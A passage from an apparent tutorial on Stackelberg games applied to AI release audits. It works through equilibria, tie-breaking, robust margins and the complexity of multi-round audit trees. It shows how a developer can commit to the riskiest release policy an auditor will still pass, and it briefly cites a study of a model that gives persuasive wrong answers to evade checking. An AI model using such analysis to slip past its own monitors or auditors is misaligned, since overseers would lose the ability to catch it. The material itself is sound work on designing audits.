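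The developer releases fast a quarter of the time in both the Nash equilibrium and the SSE, so its payoff rises from 5/3 to 3.5 entirely because the auditor behaves differently. Without a commitment, only the threat of deep reviews stops the developer from releasing everything fast, and the auditor has to carry them out on two thirds of releases. With a binding policy, the commitment restrains the developer instead, so the auditor can stop doing deep reviews.

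The auditor gains nothing from this, and the developer gets the whole benefit of the saved reviews. The auditor's payoff is 1 in both the SSE and the Nash equilibrium, and it could have secured 1 by reviewing every release deeply, without reading the policy.

### The auditor commits first

If the auditor leads, the method runs over the developer's two actions instead. Safe is a best response when 1 + 2q ≥ 5q, that is, when q ≤ 1/3. The auditor then gets 2q + (1 − q) = 1 + q, which is at most 4/3. Fast is a best response when q ≥ 1/3, and the auditor gets −2q + (1 − q) = 1 − 3q, which is at most 0. The auditor therefore commits to a light review with probability 1/3, and the developer always plays Safe, again with the tie settled in the leader's favour. The developer gets 5/3 and the auditor 4/3.

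The table compares these outcomes. Its third column gives the share of all releases that are fast and get only a light review.

| | Fast releases | Light reviews | Fast with only a light review | Developer | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer commits to its best mixture | 1/4 | all | 1/4 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Developer commits to Safe | none | all | none | 3 | 2 |
| Nobody commits | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/12 | 5/3 | 1 |
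| Auditor commits to its best mixture | none | 1/3 | none | 5/3 | 4/3 |

Each side would rather lead than follow. Whichever side leads commits to its Nash equilibrium mixture, and gains because the other side stops mixing. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, finds the same pattern in a longer game, where an inspector spreads a few inspections over many periods and the inspected party can count the visits. If the inspector commits to its equilibrium schedule, the inspected party acts legally as long as inspections remain, and the inspector gets a higher payoff than it would without the commitment.

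The simplest case has two periods, one inspection and one planned violation, and the penalty for a detected violation equals the reward for an undetected one. The inspector visits in the first period with probability 1/3 and otherwise visits in the second. The other party complies in the first period and violates in the second only if the inspection has already happened, so a violation occurs a third of the time. Even an inspector who commits to a good schedule in advance can't prevent violations once the other party knows that no inspections remain.

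### The riskiest policy that passes

In the Light program, the developer's payoff rises with p, and only the auditor's constraint limits p. The developer's optimal commitment is thus the riskiest mixture that still earns a light review. One release in four goes out fast without a deep review, three times as many as in the Nash equilibrium. The result is an equilibrium because the auditor cannot do better against this policy and the developer cannot find a policy with a higher payoff. This does not imply that the policy is safe, since harm to the public counts only to the extent that it changes one of their payoffs.

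Punishing the developer more heavily when a deep review catches a fast release does not make fast releases less frequent in this game. Suppose a fine lowers the developer's payoff in that case from 0 to −5. The SSE does not change, because the auditor never reviews deeply and the developer never pays the fine. In the Nash equilibrium, the fine makes the outcome worse. The developer still releases fast a quarter of the time, but the auditor needs fewer deep reviews to deter it from doing so more often. The share of reviews that are light rises from 1/3 to 3/4, and the share of releases that are both fast and lightly reviewed rises from 1/12 to 3/16. The developer's payoff also rises, from 5/3 to 2.5. If the auditor commits first, there are no fast releases with or without the fine, but the fine lets the auditor deter them with fewer deep reviews, which raises its payoff from 4/3 to 7/4.

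Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, derive the same effect for a pair of AI models in training. A solver answers questions and is tempted to give persuasive wrong answers, and an auditor decides whether to check them. Neither commits first. In equilibrium, the share of good answers is

(c − k) / (c + f)

where c is the auditor's reward for catching a bad answer, k is the cost of a check and f is the cost of a false alarm. The solver's penalty doesn't appear in this formula. It appears only in the formula for how often the auditor checks, and a heavier penalty means fewer checks. The outcome that Agarwal and colleagues want, good answers with no checking, is not an equilibrium as long as the solver gains anything from bad answers. They therefore keep adjusting both models' rewards during training so that the pair stays near that outcome without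 settling. On programming tasks, this cut hallucinations by up to 52% in Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model.

Changing the auditor's payoffs can lower the risk in the release example. If the auditor's payoff from approving a fast release after a light review were −6 instead of −2, it would accept light reviews only up to p = 1/8. Cheaper deep reviews, worth 1.5 to the auditor instead of 1, would have the same effect. Either change would halve the number of fast releases and lower the developer's payoff only from 3.5 to 3.25. A legislator who expects developers to lead would therefore reduce the risk more by making auditors liable for what they miss, or by giving them better access, than by raising the fines on developers.

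### What commitment is worth

The value of commitment is the difference between the leader's SSE payoff and its Nash payoff. For the developer in the release example, it is 3.5 − 5/3, or about 1.83. The developer gains 1.33 of this by committing to Safe, and committing to a mixed strategy instead adds the remaining 0.5.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives an example that amounts to the evidence example with 1 added to each of the leader's payoffs. The leader gets 2 in the Nash equilibrium, and commitment is worth another 1.5. With the paper's payoffs, a leader who commits to its second action every time gets 3 and so captures two thirds of that gain, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that a leader who cannot randomise would capture none of it. This matters for audits because a company can promise to take every precaution every time much more easily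 than it can promise to take them at random.

*Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, by von Stengel and Zamir, proves that commitment never hurts the leader in a finite two-player game where the leader can commit to any mixed strategy. Because ties can leave the leader with several possible equilibrium payoffs, the theorem compares the range of payoffs with and without commitment. The leader's lowest equilibrium payoff with commitment is at least as high as its lowest without, and the same holds for its highest.

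The guarantee also covers correlated equilibria, in which a mediator privately recommends an action to each player and both are willing to obey. Conitzer and Korzhyk give a short proof for the case where the follower breaks ties in the leader's favor. They start with the linear program for the correlated equilibrium that is best for the leader, then remove the constraints that make the leader willing to obey. This gives their merged program for the best commitment. Because removing constraints cannot lower a maximum, the leader does at least as well by committing as in any correlated equilibrium.

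If the leader can commit only to fixed actions, the guarantee no longer holds. The developer that had to announce which of two safeguards it would strengthen was certain to lose, although its Nash payoff was 0. With two auditors, each responds to the other as well as to the developer's policy, and their game may have several equilibria. Conitzer and Korzhyk note that finding the leader's best equilibrium is then NP-hard, and that even a good approximation cannot be computed in polynomial time unless P = NP. The problem becomes solvable in polynomial time again if the developer can send each auditor a private recommendation that the auditor is willing to follow, but independent auditors would have good reason to refuse such an arrangement.

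## Choosing how the auditor breaks ties, and leaving a margin

In the release example, the developer's best commitment, p = 1/4, leaves the auditor indifferent between a light review and a deep one. The developer gets a payoff of 3.5 only if the auditor picks Light, because Deep would give the developer just 0.75. In a weak Stackelberg equilibrium, the auditor breaks every tie in the way that is worst for the developer.

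### Why the best commitment sits at a tie

As long as the auditor's response stays the same, the developer's expected payoff is linear in the probabilities it commits to, so it is highest at a corner of the region where that response is best. Some corners are pure commitments, such as making every release safe. At any other corner, a second response is equally good for the auditor. So when the developer's best commitment is mixed, it has usually shifted the probabilities in its own favor until the auditor is about to switch responses.

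The standard defence of favourable tie-breaking is that the developer can make it unnecessary with a small change in strategy, as in the evidence example. If the developer releases 24.9% of its models fast, the auditor strictly prefers Light and the developer still gets 3.498. The developer can get as close to 3.5 as it likes by moving that share closer to 25%.

Under the weak rule, the developer has no best commitment. At p = 1/4 the auditor picks Deep, and any smaller p is worse than one slightly closer to 1/4. The developer's payoff can therefore get as close to 3.5 as it likes but never reach it. *Leadership with commitment to mixed strategies* (von Stengel and Zamir, 2004) shows that the leader's possible equilibrium payoffs form an interval, which shrinks to a single number in generic games (those without coincidences among the payoffs). In the release example, the interval is the single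 number 3.5.

The same problem arises when the auditor leads. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies an agency that announces how often it will audit benefit claims and assumes the claimants will settle on the equilibrium that is worst for it. In the paper's example, half of the applicants qualify for a payment of 1 and half for a payment of 2. A false claim for the larger payment brings a penalty of 4 if the agency audits it. If the agency audits exactly a quarter of the larger claims, applicants who qualify for only 1 are indifferent between lying and telling the truth. The agency's payoff is then 0.25 per applicant if those applicants all lie, but almost 1.875 if it audits slightly more than a quarter. Das and colleagues therefore compute a policy whose payoff comes within a chosen distance of the limit.

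*Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) offers another defence, which is that a single indifferent follower may as well choose the action the leader prefers. This is less plausible with several followers, because another equilibrium may be better for some of them and worse for none. It is also an odd assumption about an auditor, whose job is to be independent of the developer. The defence based on a small shift is stronger because it doesn't rely on the follower's goodwill, but it does not work in every game.

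### When a small shift is not enough

Suppose the auditor has a third option, Quiet, which is a light review with findings that it keeps private. Quiet pays the auditor exactly what Light does, and it pays the developer 1 more:

| | Light | Quiet | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | 3, 2 | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **Fast** | 5, −2 | 6, −2 | 0, 1 |

The developer's best commitment is still p = 1/4. If the auditor breaks ties in the developer's favour, it chooses Quiet and the developer gets 4.5. If it breaks ties against the developer, the developer can get arbitrarily close to 3.5 but cannot reach it. Changing p cannot break the tie, because the auditor values Light and Quiet equally at every p. A small payment for confidentiality would tip the auditor towards Quiet, and a small reputational gain from publishing would tip it towards Light. The gap between 3.5 and 4.5 therefore comes from a detail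 of the auditor's payoffs that the table omits.

A shift can also fail when the follower's options are not identical. Guo, Gan and colleagues (2018), in *On the Inducibility of Stackelberg Equilibrium for Security Games*, give an example with four sites and one guard, who can cover either the first three sites together or the fourth alone. Let c be the probability that the guard covers the first three. An attacker expects the following payoffs:

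- Site 1: 1 − 2c
- Site 2: 2 − 4c
- Site 3: 3 − 6c
- Site 4: 12c − 8

At c = 1/2, the first three sites are all worth 0 to the attacker, and the fourth is worth −2. The defender gains 100 from stopping an attack on site 2 and loses nothing if one succeeds. In the SSE, the attacker breaks the tie in the defender's favor by choosing site 2, which gives the defender 50. But no commitment makes site 2 the attacker's only best choice. If c is slightly lower, the attacker prefers site 3, and if it is slightly higher, site 1. Either way, the defender gets about 0. The defender can get about 8.8 by setting c just above 9/14, where the attacker strictly prefers site 4.

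Guo and colleagues call a response inducible if some commitment makes it the follower's unique best response. Their inducible Stackelberg equilibrium is the leader's best commitment when only inducible responses count. The definition treats responses that always give the follower the same payoff, such as Light and Quiet, as one response, and the leader assumes the follower will choose whichever is worst for the leader. This equilibrium always exists, and the leader cannot guarantee itself more by making tiny adjustments to any other commitment. With Quiet in the game, the equilibrium gives the developer a payoff of 3.5.

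One linear program can check whether a response is inducible. It finds the largest margin by which the leader can make that response better than every other, and the response is inducible if the margin is above zero. If the follower has no identical responses, the leader can then delete the responses that are not inducible and solve for the SSE of the remaining game. In tests by Guo and colleagues, this took almost the same time as computing the ordinary SSE.

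They also measured how often the SSE payoff is too high, and how often another commitment would be better, in random security games with 400 to 800 targets and a few guards. Across ten settings, the SSE payoff exceeded what the defender could guarantee in 18% to 38% of games. In 4% to 14%, a different commitment had a higher guarantee. Both problems arise because each patrol covers a fixed set of targets. If guards can skip any stop on a route, an SSE in which the attacked target has some protection is also an inducible equilibrium, and the standard defence of the SSE works. A developer could face a similar restriction if it had to adopt or drop its safeguards in whole packages.

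### Mixed commitments are almost always unstable

Even when a small shift works, the exact SSE commitment can be risky to announce. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call an SSE unstable if the follower has another best response to the same commitment that gives the leader strictly less. The SSE in the release example is unstable because switching from Light to Deep leaves the auditor's payoff unchanged and lowers the developer's by 2.75.

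Their main theorem covers one-round games with finitely many actions. If the follower's payoffs are fixed and the leader's are drawn at random from any continuous distribution, then with probability one the leader has a single best commitment, which is either pure, or mixed and unstable. If the follower's payoffs are random too, a pure best commitment is also stable with probability one. The requirement that the follower's payoffs be random matters for Quiet, because the auditor is indifferent between Light and Quiet even when the developer commits to making every release safe.

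The proof is short when each player has two actions. A mixed optimum occurs where the follower is indifferent, and the follower's payoffs alone determine that point. For the SSE to be stable, both responses would have to give the leader the same payoff there, which has probability zero when the leader's payoffs are random. Bulinski and colleagues also show that the tie is rarely worth little to the leader. If the leader's payoffs are spread evenly between −W and W, the probability that the best commitment is mixed and the tie is worth at most Δ to the leader is at most a constant times Δ/W.

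This is consistent with von Stengel and Zamir's result because the theorem is about the commitment itself, while their result is about the payoff the leader can approach. A developer can get very close to 3.5, but the closer it gets, the smaller the mistake that would make the auditor switch.

*On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016) shows that if a pure commitment is optimal in a non-degenerate two-player game, it forms a Nash equilibrium with the follower's best response. Otherwise the leader could gain by playing a better action with some small probability, without making the follower switch. Together with the earlier result, this implies that when commitment earns the leader more than any Nash equilibrium would, the leader's best commitment almost always lies at an unstable tie.

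Zero-sum games are an exception, since ties make no difference to the leader there. The theorem also doesn't carry over directly to audits with several rounds. Two strategies that differ only after an event that never happens lead to the same payoffs, so some payoffs in those games are equal by construction.

### Errors about the auditor's payoffs

The tie at p = 1/4 depends on the developer knowing exactly how much the auditor loses from letting a fast release through. This loss is 2 in the table. If it is actually 2.2, a light review at p = 1/4 is worth only 0.95 to the auditor, so the auditor reviews deeply. The developer then gets 0.75 instead of the 3.5 it expected.

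If the loss is C, the auditor still chooses a light review when 2(1 − p) − Cp ≥ 1, which simplifies to C ≤ 1/p − 2. The table shows how much room for error the developer gets by releasing fewer models fast. Its third column uses the original loss of 2.

| Share released fast | Developer's payoff from a light review | Auditor's gain from Light over Deep | Largest loss C that still allows a light review |
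|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.24 | 3.48 | 0.04 | 2.17 |
| 0.20 | 3.4 | 0.2 | 3 |
| 0.15 | 3.3 | 0.4 | 4.67 |
| 0.10 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 8 |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | no limit |

At p = 0.2 the developer gives up 0.1 but can underestimate the auditor's loss by up to a third without triggering a deep review. Assuming that p = 0.2 is safe, this margin is worthwhile if a commitment right at the tie would have more than about a 4% chance of triggering one. A developer can only estimate how much a missed harm would damage an auditor's reputation or legal position, so it will seldom be 96% sure that the auditor's loss is no higher than its estimate.

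The auditor benefits from this caution. If its loss from a missed harm really is 2, its payoff rises from 1 to 1.2 when the developer moves from p = 0.25 to p = 0.2. An auditor may therefore want to keep the developer uncertain about the size of that loss. In this game the uncertainty also benefits the public, because fewer models go out fast.

### Building in a margin

Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, turn this kind of margin into a solution concept. The leader assumes that the follower may choose any action whose payoff is less than δ below the best available:

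BR_δ(x) = { y : u₂(x, y) > max over y′ of u₂(x, y′) − δ }

The leader then chooses the commitment with the highest payoff against the worst action in that set. Unlike a weak Stackelberg equilibrium, a robust one exists for every δ above zero. This depends on the strict inequality, because with ≥ the leader may have no optimal commitment. The leader doesn't need to know whether the follower falls short because it miscalculated or because the leader is wrong about the follower's payoffs.

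In the release example, the developer has to make Light better than Deep by at least δ, so 1 − 4p ≥ δ. Its best commitment is p = (1 − δ)/4, which guarantees it 3.5 − δ/2. With a tolerance of δ = 0.2, p is 0.2 and the payoff is 3.4, as in the table. The guarantee falls gradually to 3 as δ rises to 1. Above δ = 1, the developer can't rule out a deep review even by making every release safe, and its guarantee drops to 1.

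Gan and colleagues prove a general limit on the cost of the margin. Let Δ be the inducibility gap, the largest margin by which the leader can make every one of the follower's actions best, each with its own commitment. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and δ is smaller than Δ, the leader's robust payoff is at least

SSE payoff − δ/Δ

The proof mixes the SSE commitment with the commitment that most strongly favours the desired response, giving the second a weight of δ/Δ. In the release example, this mixes p = 1/4 with p = 0, which happens to produce the exact robust optimum. The bound is loose, since for δ = 0.2 it limits the developer's loss to 1 in the example's units, while the true loss is 0.1.

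The guarantee fails when Δ is zero, as it is when the game includes Quiet, because neither Light nor Quiet is ever strictly better than the other. As δ shrinks, the developer's robust payoff approaches 3.5 rather than the strong value of 4.5.

Robust commitments are also harder to compute. Gan and colleagues' exact method takes time exponential in the number of follower actions, and they prove that even a close approximation is NP-hard. A developer can keep the problem polynomial by changing the constraints of the ordinary linear programs to require that the desired response beat every other by at least δ. This may be more cautious than necessary, because the developer might not mind which of several responses it gets. But this method has the same guarantee, because the commitment in Gan and colleagues' proof satisfies these constraints.

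*Robust Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games and Extension to Limited Lookahead* (Kroer, Farina and Sandholm, 2017) covers games with several rounds. The leader specifies a range for the follower's payoff at each possible ending, then maximises its own payoff assuming the follower's payoffs are those in the ranges that are worst for the leader. In the release example, a developer who knew only that the auditor's loss was between 1 and 3 would again choose p = 0.2. Because each ending has its own range, the method suits a developer who is unsure about one consequence for the auditor, such as legal liability, but confident about the rest.

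Kroer and colleagues tested the method on a game in which two patrols try to catch an intruder heading for one of three exits. A leader who trusted its estimates of the intruder's payoffs expected 0.842, but its payoff could fall to 0.474 when the exits were worth up to one unit more or less to the intruder than the leader thought. A leader who planned for errors of that size got at least 0.688. When the errors reached two units, however, that leader's payoff could fall to 0.417, which is worse than if it had ignored uncertainty. Planning for too narrow a range may therefore give a false sense of safety. A leader who planned for errors of up to two units got 0.667 in every test, even when the errors reached three units.

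Solving the game took longer with payoff ranges than with exact payoffs. In the smaller version, which has about 88,000 positions, the time rose from 1 second to between 24 and 64 seconds. With about 194,000 positions, it rose from 40 seconds to as much as 27 minutes.

### Slips and unexpected events

Even a player who knows all the payoffs may occasionally make a mistake. Game theorists model this with "trembles", small probabilities that a player takes an action it did not intend. They solve the game with trembles and then let the probabilities shrink towards zero.

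Farina, Marchesi and colleagues show in *Trembling-Hand Perfection in Extensive-Form Games with Commitment* that this can overturn an SSE. In audit terms, one of their games lets the auditor choose between two reviews. The ordinary review gives each side a payoff of 1. The second gives the developer 10 and the auditor 1 if the developer cooperates, and gives both 0 if it doesn't. If the developer commits to full cooperation, the auditor is indifferent, and in the SSE the auditor chooses the second review, so the developer gets 10. If the developer fails to cooperate even once in a thousand audits, the auditor's expected payoff from the second review falls to 0.999, so the auditor chooses the ordinary review and the developer gets 1. The developer can't add a margin because it can't commit to more than full cooperation.

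The solutions with trembles therefore may not approach any SSE as the trembles vanish. Farina and colleagues prove that these solutions do approach a Stackelberg equilibrium in a broader sense, meaning a commitment that is optimal under at least one tie-breaking rule. Deciding whether any such equilibrium gives the leader at least a given payoff is NP-hard.

Trembles also matter for promises about situations that the developer never expects to arise. Suppose a developer can accept a limited audit, which gives both sides a payoff of 5, or open its systems. If it opens them, the auditor can sign off, which gives the developer 10 and the auditor 1, or object, which gives the auditor 0. After an objection, the developer gets 1 if it responds and 0 if it doesn't. In the SSE the auditor never objects, so it doesn't matter how the developer promises to handle objections. If the auditor might object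 by mistake, promising to respond is better. Payoff ranges do not lead the developer to this promise. If they allow for an auditor that prefers to object, the developer chooses the limited audit instead.

Marchesi, Farina and colleagues (2018), in *Quasi-Perfect Stackelberg Equilibrium*, define a refinement that fills this gap. The leader's commitment has to be optimal at every point where it might have to act, including points reached only by mistake. Each player allows for the other's future mistakes but not its own. Their algorithm finds approximate solutions in games with thousands of positions. The refinement would help a developer write the parts of a safety framework that deal with unlikely findings, but it does not protect against a wrong estimate of the auditor's payoffs.

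### Which solution to use in an audit

A developer choosing a policy should begin with the SSE, since no commitment can earn it more than the SSE payoff. It should then test whether the auditor's response in that equilibrium is inducible. If it isn't, the developer should plan with the inducible equilibrium, and where two responses are always worth the same to the auditor, it should count on the one that is worse for the developer. In both cases it should then move back from the tie by a margin that covers its uncertainty about the auditor's payoffs, with a single tolerance δ if any of its payoff estimates could be wrong and separate ranges if it knows which ones are uncertain. The weak value is a useful check, because a large gap between it and the strong value means the developer is relying on the auditor to break ties in its favour. For a policy with several rounds, the developer should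 also choose its responses to unlikely findings as if those findings will happen.

A regulator estimating how much risk a developer might take should use the strong solution without a margin. In the release example, a margin would understate the share of fast releases. A pessimistic tie-breaking rule would also rule out the possibility that the auditor keeps its findings private when Quiet is available.

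## Writing a multi-round audit as a game tree and solving it exactly

In the release example each side chooses once, but in a real audit the developer reports, the auditor tests something, and both then decide what to do next. Game theorists write such a process as a game tree, or extensive form. Each node is a position in the game, each branch is a move, and each ending has a payoff for both players. A node belongs to the developer, the auditor or chance, and the branches at a chance node have fixed probabilities that both sides know.

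### A three-round audit

In an example audit with three rounds, the developer runs its system each round in one of two configurations, with all safeguards on or with some of them off. The developer also sends one of four reports: no concerns, minor concerns, serious concerns, or nothing to report yet. The auditor sees the report but not the configuration, and picks one of three tests. The developer sees which test the auditor picked, and the next round begins. Both players receive their payoffs after the third round.

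The developer has eight possible moves in a round and the auditor has three, so each round multiplies the number of possible histories by 24. Three rounds give 13,824 endings, and the whole tree has 19,233 nodes.

This tree leaves out test results. A test would normally come back clean or not, depending partly on the hidden configuration and partly on luck, so the tree would need a chance node after each test. With two possible results per test, the number of endings rises to 110,592. Without results, a test changes the payoffs, but the auditor learns nothing from it during the audit. The tree is therefore too simple to describe a real audit, but it is large enough to show where the computation becomes difficult.

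Because the configuration is hidden, the auditor cannot tell some positions apart. An information set is a group of such positions, and the player must act the same way in all of them. In the first round the auditor has four information sets, one for each report, with two positions in each. In the second round it knows the first report, its own first test and the second report, so there are 4 × 3 × 4 = 48 sets of four positions. The third round has 576 sets of eight positions, so the auditor has 628 sets in total. The developer sees everything, so each of its 601 nodes is a separate information set.

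The auditor still knows the developer's policy and can use it to judge which position the game is probably in. Suppose the policy is to have all safeguards on half the time, to report no concerns whenever all are on, and to report no concerns half the time when some are off. After a report of no concerns, the probability that all safeguards are on is 2/3.

The methods below also assume perfect recall, meaning that players remember everything they have seen and done. *On the Complexity of the Optimal Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (2025) states this as a condition on the tree, requiring that a player reach every position in an information set by the same sequence of its own actions. The audit tree meets this condition because the auditor keeps its earlier reports and tests on file. The condition would fail if the audit firm changed its staff every round and lost the files.

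### Why the sequence form matters

A pure strategy assigns one action to each information set. With three tests and 628 information sets, the auditor has 3⁶²⁸ pure strategies, or about 10³⁰⁰. Many of them differ only in what the auditor would do in situations that its own earlier choices rule out. For example, an auditor who always starts with the first test doesn't need a plan for what to do after starting with the second. A reduced pure strategy leaves out those instructions. It covers 4 information sets in the first round, 16 in the second and 64 in the third, so there are 3⁸⁴ reduced strategies, or about 10⁴⁰.

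The one-round method needs a linear program for each follower strategy, so this audit would take about 10⁴⁰ programs with about 10⁴⁰ constraints each.

A behavioural strategy is much shorter because it gives a probability to each action at each information set separately. The auditor needs only three numbers for each of its 628 sets. With perfect recall, a player loses nothing by using a behavioural strategy, because every mixture of pure strategies has a behavioural strategy that reaches each ending with the same probability. However, the probability of an ending is the product of the probabilities along the path to it, and a linear program cannot contain products of unknowns.

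The sequence form, which Koller, Megiddo and von Stengel developed in the 1990s, avoids the products by making them the unknowns. A sequence is a list of one player's own actions from the start of the game to some point in it. Suppose the auditor answers a first report of minor concerns with test 1 half of the time, and then answers a second report of serious concerns with test 3 a third of the time. The sequence of those two actions has weight 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. A full set of such weights is called a realization plan, and it has to satisfy two conditions:

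- The empty sequence has weight 1.
- At each information set, the weights of the sequences that continue from it add up to the weight of the sequence that leads to it.

In the example, the three possible tests after the second report have weights that add up to 1/2. Dividing 1/6 by 1/2 recovers the behavioural probability of 1/3.

Each information set adds one sequence per action, so the auditor has 3 × 628 + 1 = 1,885 sequences and the developer has 8 × 601 + 1 = 4,809. If one player's plan is fixed, expected payoffs are linear in the other's weights, so a zero-sum game with any number of rounds can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the tree. A general-sum Stackelberg game is harder to solve, even in this compact form.

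### Which trees are easy to solve

Letchford's *Computational Aspects of Stackelberg Games* (2013) sets out the main results, many of which he first published with Conitzer in 2010. The easy case is a two-player tree without chance in which both players see every earlier move. For such a tree with n decision nodes and m endings, his algorithm finds the best mixed commitment in time proportional to nm².

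The algorithm represents each ending as a point on a graph, with the follower's payoff on one axis and the leader's on the other, and works backward from the endings to the start. When the leader moves, it can randomize between two branches, so it can reach any point on the line segment joining a point from one branch to a point from the other. When the follower moves, the algorithm keeps a branch's points only if they give the follower at least as much as it could get from any other branch under the harshest punishment the leader can commit to there. At the start of the game, the algorithm picks the remaining point with the highest payoff for the leader and traces back the commitments that lead to it.

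This works because a set of points contains everything the leader needs to know about a branch. The method fails when the game includes chance, even if both players still see everything. The problem then becomes NP-hard, which Letchford proves by encoding the knapsack problem as a game. The knapsack problem is to choose the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays within a limit.

In audit terms, suppose the auditor first chooses whether to accept the audit or refuse it at a fixed loss. If it accepts, chance picks one of many equally likely disputes. In each dispute, the developer can force a concession by threatening a fight that would hurt the auditor just as much as conceding. Concessions differ in how much the developer gains and how much the auditor loses. The auditor accepts the audit only if its expected loss from concessions is no greater than the loss from refusing. The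 developer therefore has to choose the most valuable set of threats that keeps the auditor's expected loss within that limit, which is the knapsack problem. It can't settle each dispute separately because the losses from all of them count toward the same limit.

Bošanský and colleagues show that a good approximation is still possible in trees of this kind. For each node, their algorithm builds a table that lists the leader's possible payoffs in small steps, along with the highest payoff the follower can get while the leader secures each one. The algorithm can bring the leader within any chosen distance ε of its best payoff. Its running time grows in proportion to the size of the tree, the cube of its height and 1/ε³, so halving ε makes it take eight times as long.

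### Why hidden information makes the problem hard

Hidden moves make the problem hard even without chance. Bošanský and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard when the players sometimes move simultaneously. This result also covers the hidden moves in the audit tree, because moving simultaneously with the developer is equivalent to moving after it without seeing what it did. Letchford proves that the problem is also NP-hard in the opposite case, where only the leader cannot see some of the follower's moves.

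The branch-by-branch method fails on the audit tree because the developer can't work out the value of each branch separately. After a first report of no concerns, the auditor has to choose one test for two positions, one with all safeguards on and one with some off. Its best choice depends on how likely each position is, which the developer determines by how often it sends this report in each configuration. If the developer sends the report more often with safeguards off, the auditor may switch to a tougher test, which the developer would then also face with all safeguards on. By the third round, each choice of test applies to eight positions, whose probabilities depend on everything the developer might have done since the start.

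Letchford's proof uses the same kind of link to encode 3SAT, a logic puzzle with a list of conditions. Each condition names three true-or-false settings and requires at least one of them to hold. In his game, the leader picks the settings without seeing which condition the follower has chosen to check. Each setting appears in many conditions, so the leader cannot adjust it to suit one without affecting the others. The leader gets a positive payoff only if it can satisfy every condition at once.

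A game with hidden information can still be easy to solve. The release example also hides the developer's action, but it takes only two small linear programs to solve because the auditor has only two strategies. In a tree, the number of strategies can grow exponentially with the number of nodes. Each linear program is still manageable in sequence form, but there are far too many of them.

The table summarises known results for two players. The last column covers commitments in which the leader also sends recommendations to the follower.

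| Type of tree | Ordinary commitment | Commitment with recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| All moves visible, no chance | polynomial | polynomial |
| All moves visible, with chance | NP-hard, with a good approximation | polynomial |
| Simultaneous moves, no chance | NP-hard, approximation an open question in 2015 | polynomial |
| Other hidden moves, no chance | NP-hard | polynomial |
| Other hidden moves, with chance | NP-hard, and hard to approximate | a linear program gives an upper bound |

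Farina and colleagues point out the difficulty of approximation in the last row, which already arises in one-round games where the follower's payoffs are drawn at random and the leader doesn't see the draw. If the number of possible followers can grow, no polynomial-time method can guarantee the leader any fixed fraction of its best payoff unless P = NP. An audit with random test results belongs in this row.

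Letchford proves that finding the best mixed commitment against two followers is NP-hard, even when everyone sees every move and chance plays no part. Adding a regulator who responds alongside the auditor would therefore make the one easy case NP-hard. But if the developer commits only to fixed actions, that case can still be solved in polynomial time with any number of players.

One type of multi-round game with hidden information can be solved efficiently, but the uninformed side leads. In *Automated Dynamic Mechanism Design* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2021), the leader commits to how it will act on a series of reports, and the follower, who sees the true state, decides what to report. An auditor could use such a model to plan its response to a developer's reports. For a fixed number of rounds, the leader's best policy can be computed in polynomial time. With many rounds, it is NP-hard to guarantee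 the leader more than about seven eighths of its best payoff. If the follower cares only about the current round, computing time grows linearly with the number of rounds.

In Zhang and Conitzer's model, the follower controls only its reports, while the state changes through chance and the leader's actions. The developer in the audit tree also chooses the configuration, so their algorithm would not solve that tree even if the auditor were the leader.

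### One program with yes-or-no variables

Bošanský and Čermák (2015), in *Sequence-Form Algorithm for Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games*, replace the long list of linear programs with a single mixed-integer program. This is a linear program in which some of the unknowns must be whole numbers, here 0 or 1. It has five kinds of unknowns:

- r₁(σ) is the weight of each developer sequence σ.
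- r₂(σ) is 1 if the auditor's chosen strategy includes the sequence σ, and 0 if not.
- v(I) is the auditor's best expected payoff from information set I onwards, weighted by the probability that the developer's moves lead there.
- s(σ) is the slack of an auditor sequence, meaning how much the auditor would lose by taking its last action instead of the best one available.
- w(z) is the weight that the two strategies together give to ending z.

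The program maximises the developer's expected payoff

Σ w(z) u₁(z) C(z)

where C(z) is the probability that chance makes the moves needed to reach z. In the audit tree C(z) is always 1. Both r₁ and r₂ have to be valid realization plans. For every auditor sequence σ, whose last action belongs to information set I, the program also requires

v(I) = s(σ) + Σ v(I′) + Σ r₁(σ₁) g₂(σ₁, σ)

The first sum covers the information sets I′ that the auditor might reach next after σ. The second covers the endings the auditor reaches without making another choice, where g₂ is the auditor's payoff multiplied by the probability of the chance moves. Since slack can't be negative, v(I) is at least the payoff from any action at I.

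The yes-or-no variables enter through one more condition, in which M is a large constant:

0 ≤ s(σ) ≤ (1 − r₂(σ)) M

If the auditor plays a sequence σ, r₂(σ) is 1 and the slack must be zero, so the last action in σ must be at least as good for the auditor as any other action at that information set. If the auditor does not play σ, the slack can be as large as M, a bound too high to have any effect. The program can therefore select any auditor strategy that is a best response to the developer's commitment, and it breaks ties in the developer's favor, as in any SSE.

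The last conditions set the weights of the endings. Each w(z) can be no larger than either player's weight for their own sequence leading to z. In a game without chance, all the w(z) must add up to 1, which forces each to equal the product of the two players' weights without any multiplication. With chance, each w(z) in that sum must be multiplied by C(z). Bošanský and Čermák's printed constraint omits C(z), so anyone adding test results to the audit tree would have to include it.

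The release example shows how the conditions fit together. It is a tree in which the developer picks Safe or Fast and the auditor picks a review at a single information set. If p is the weight of Fast, the program has two equations for the auditor's payoff:

v = s(Light) + 2(1 − p) − 2p

v = s(Deep) + 1

Setting r₂(Light) to 1 makes s(Light) zero, so v = 2 − 4p and s(Deep) = 1 − 4p. Slack cannot be negative, so p is at most 1/4, and the developer's payoff of 3 + 2p reaches its maximum of 3.5 at p = 1/4. Setting r₂(Deep) to 1 instead requires p to be at least 1/4 and gives the developer at most 0.75. The single program contains both linear programs that solved this game earlier.

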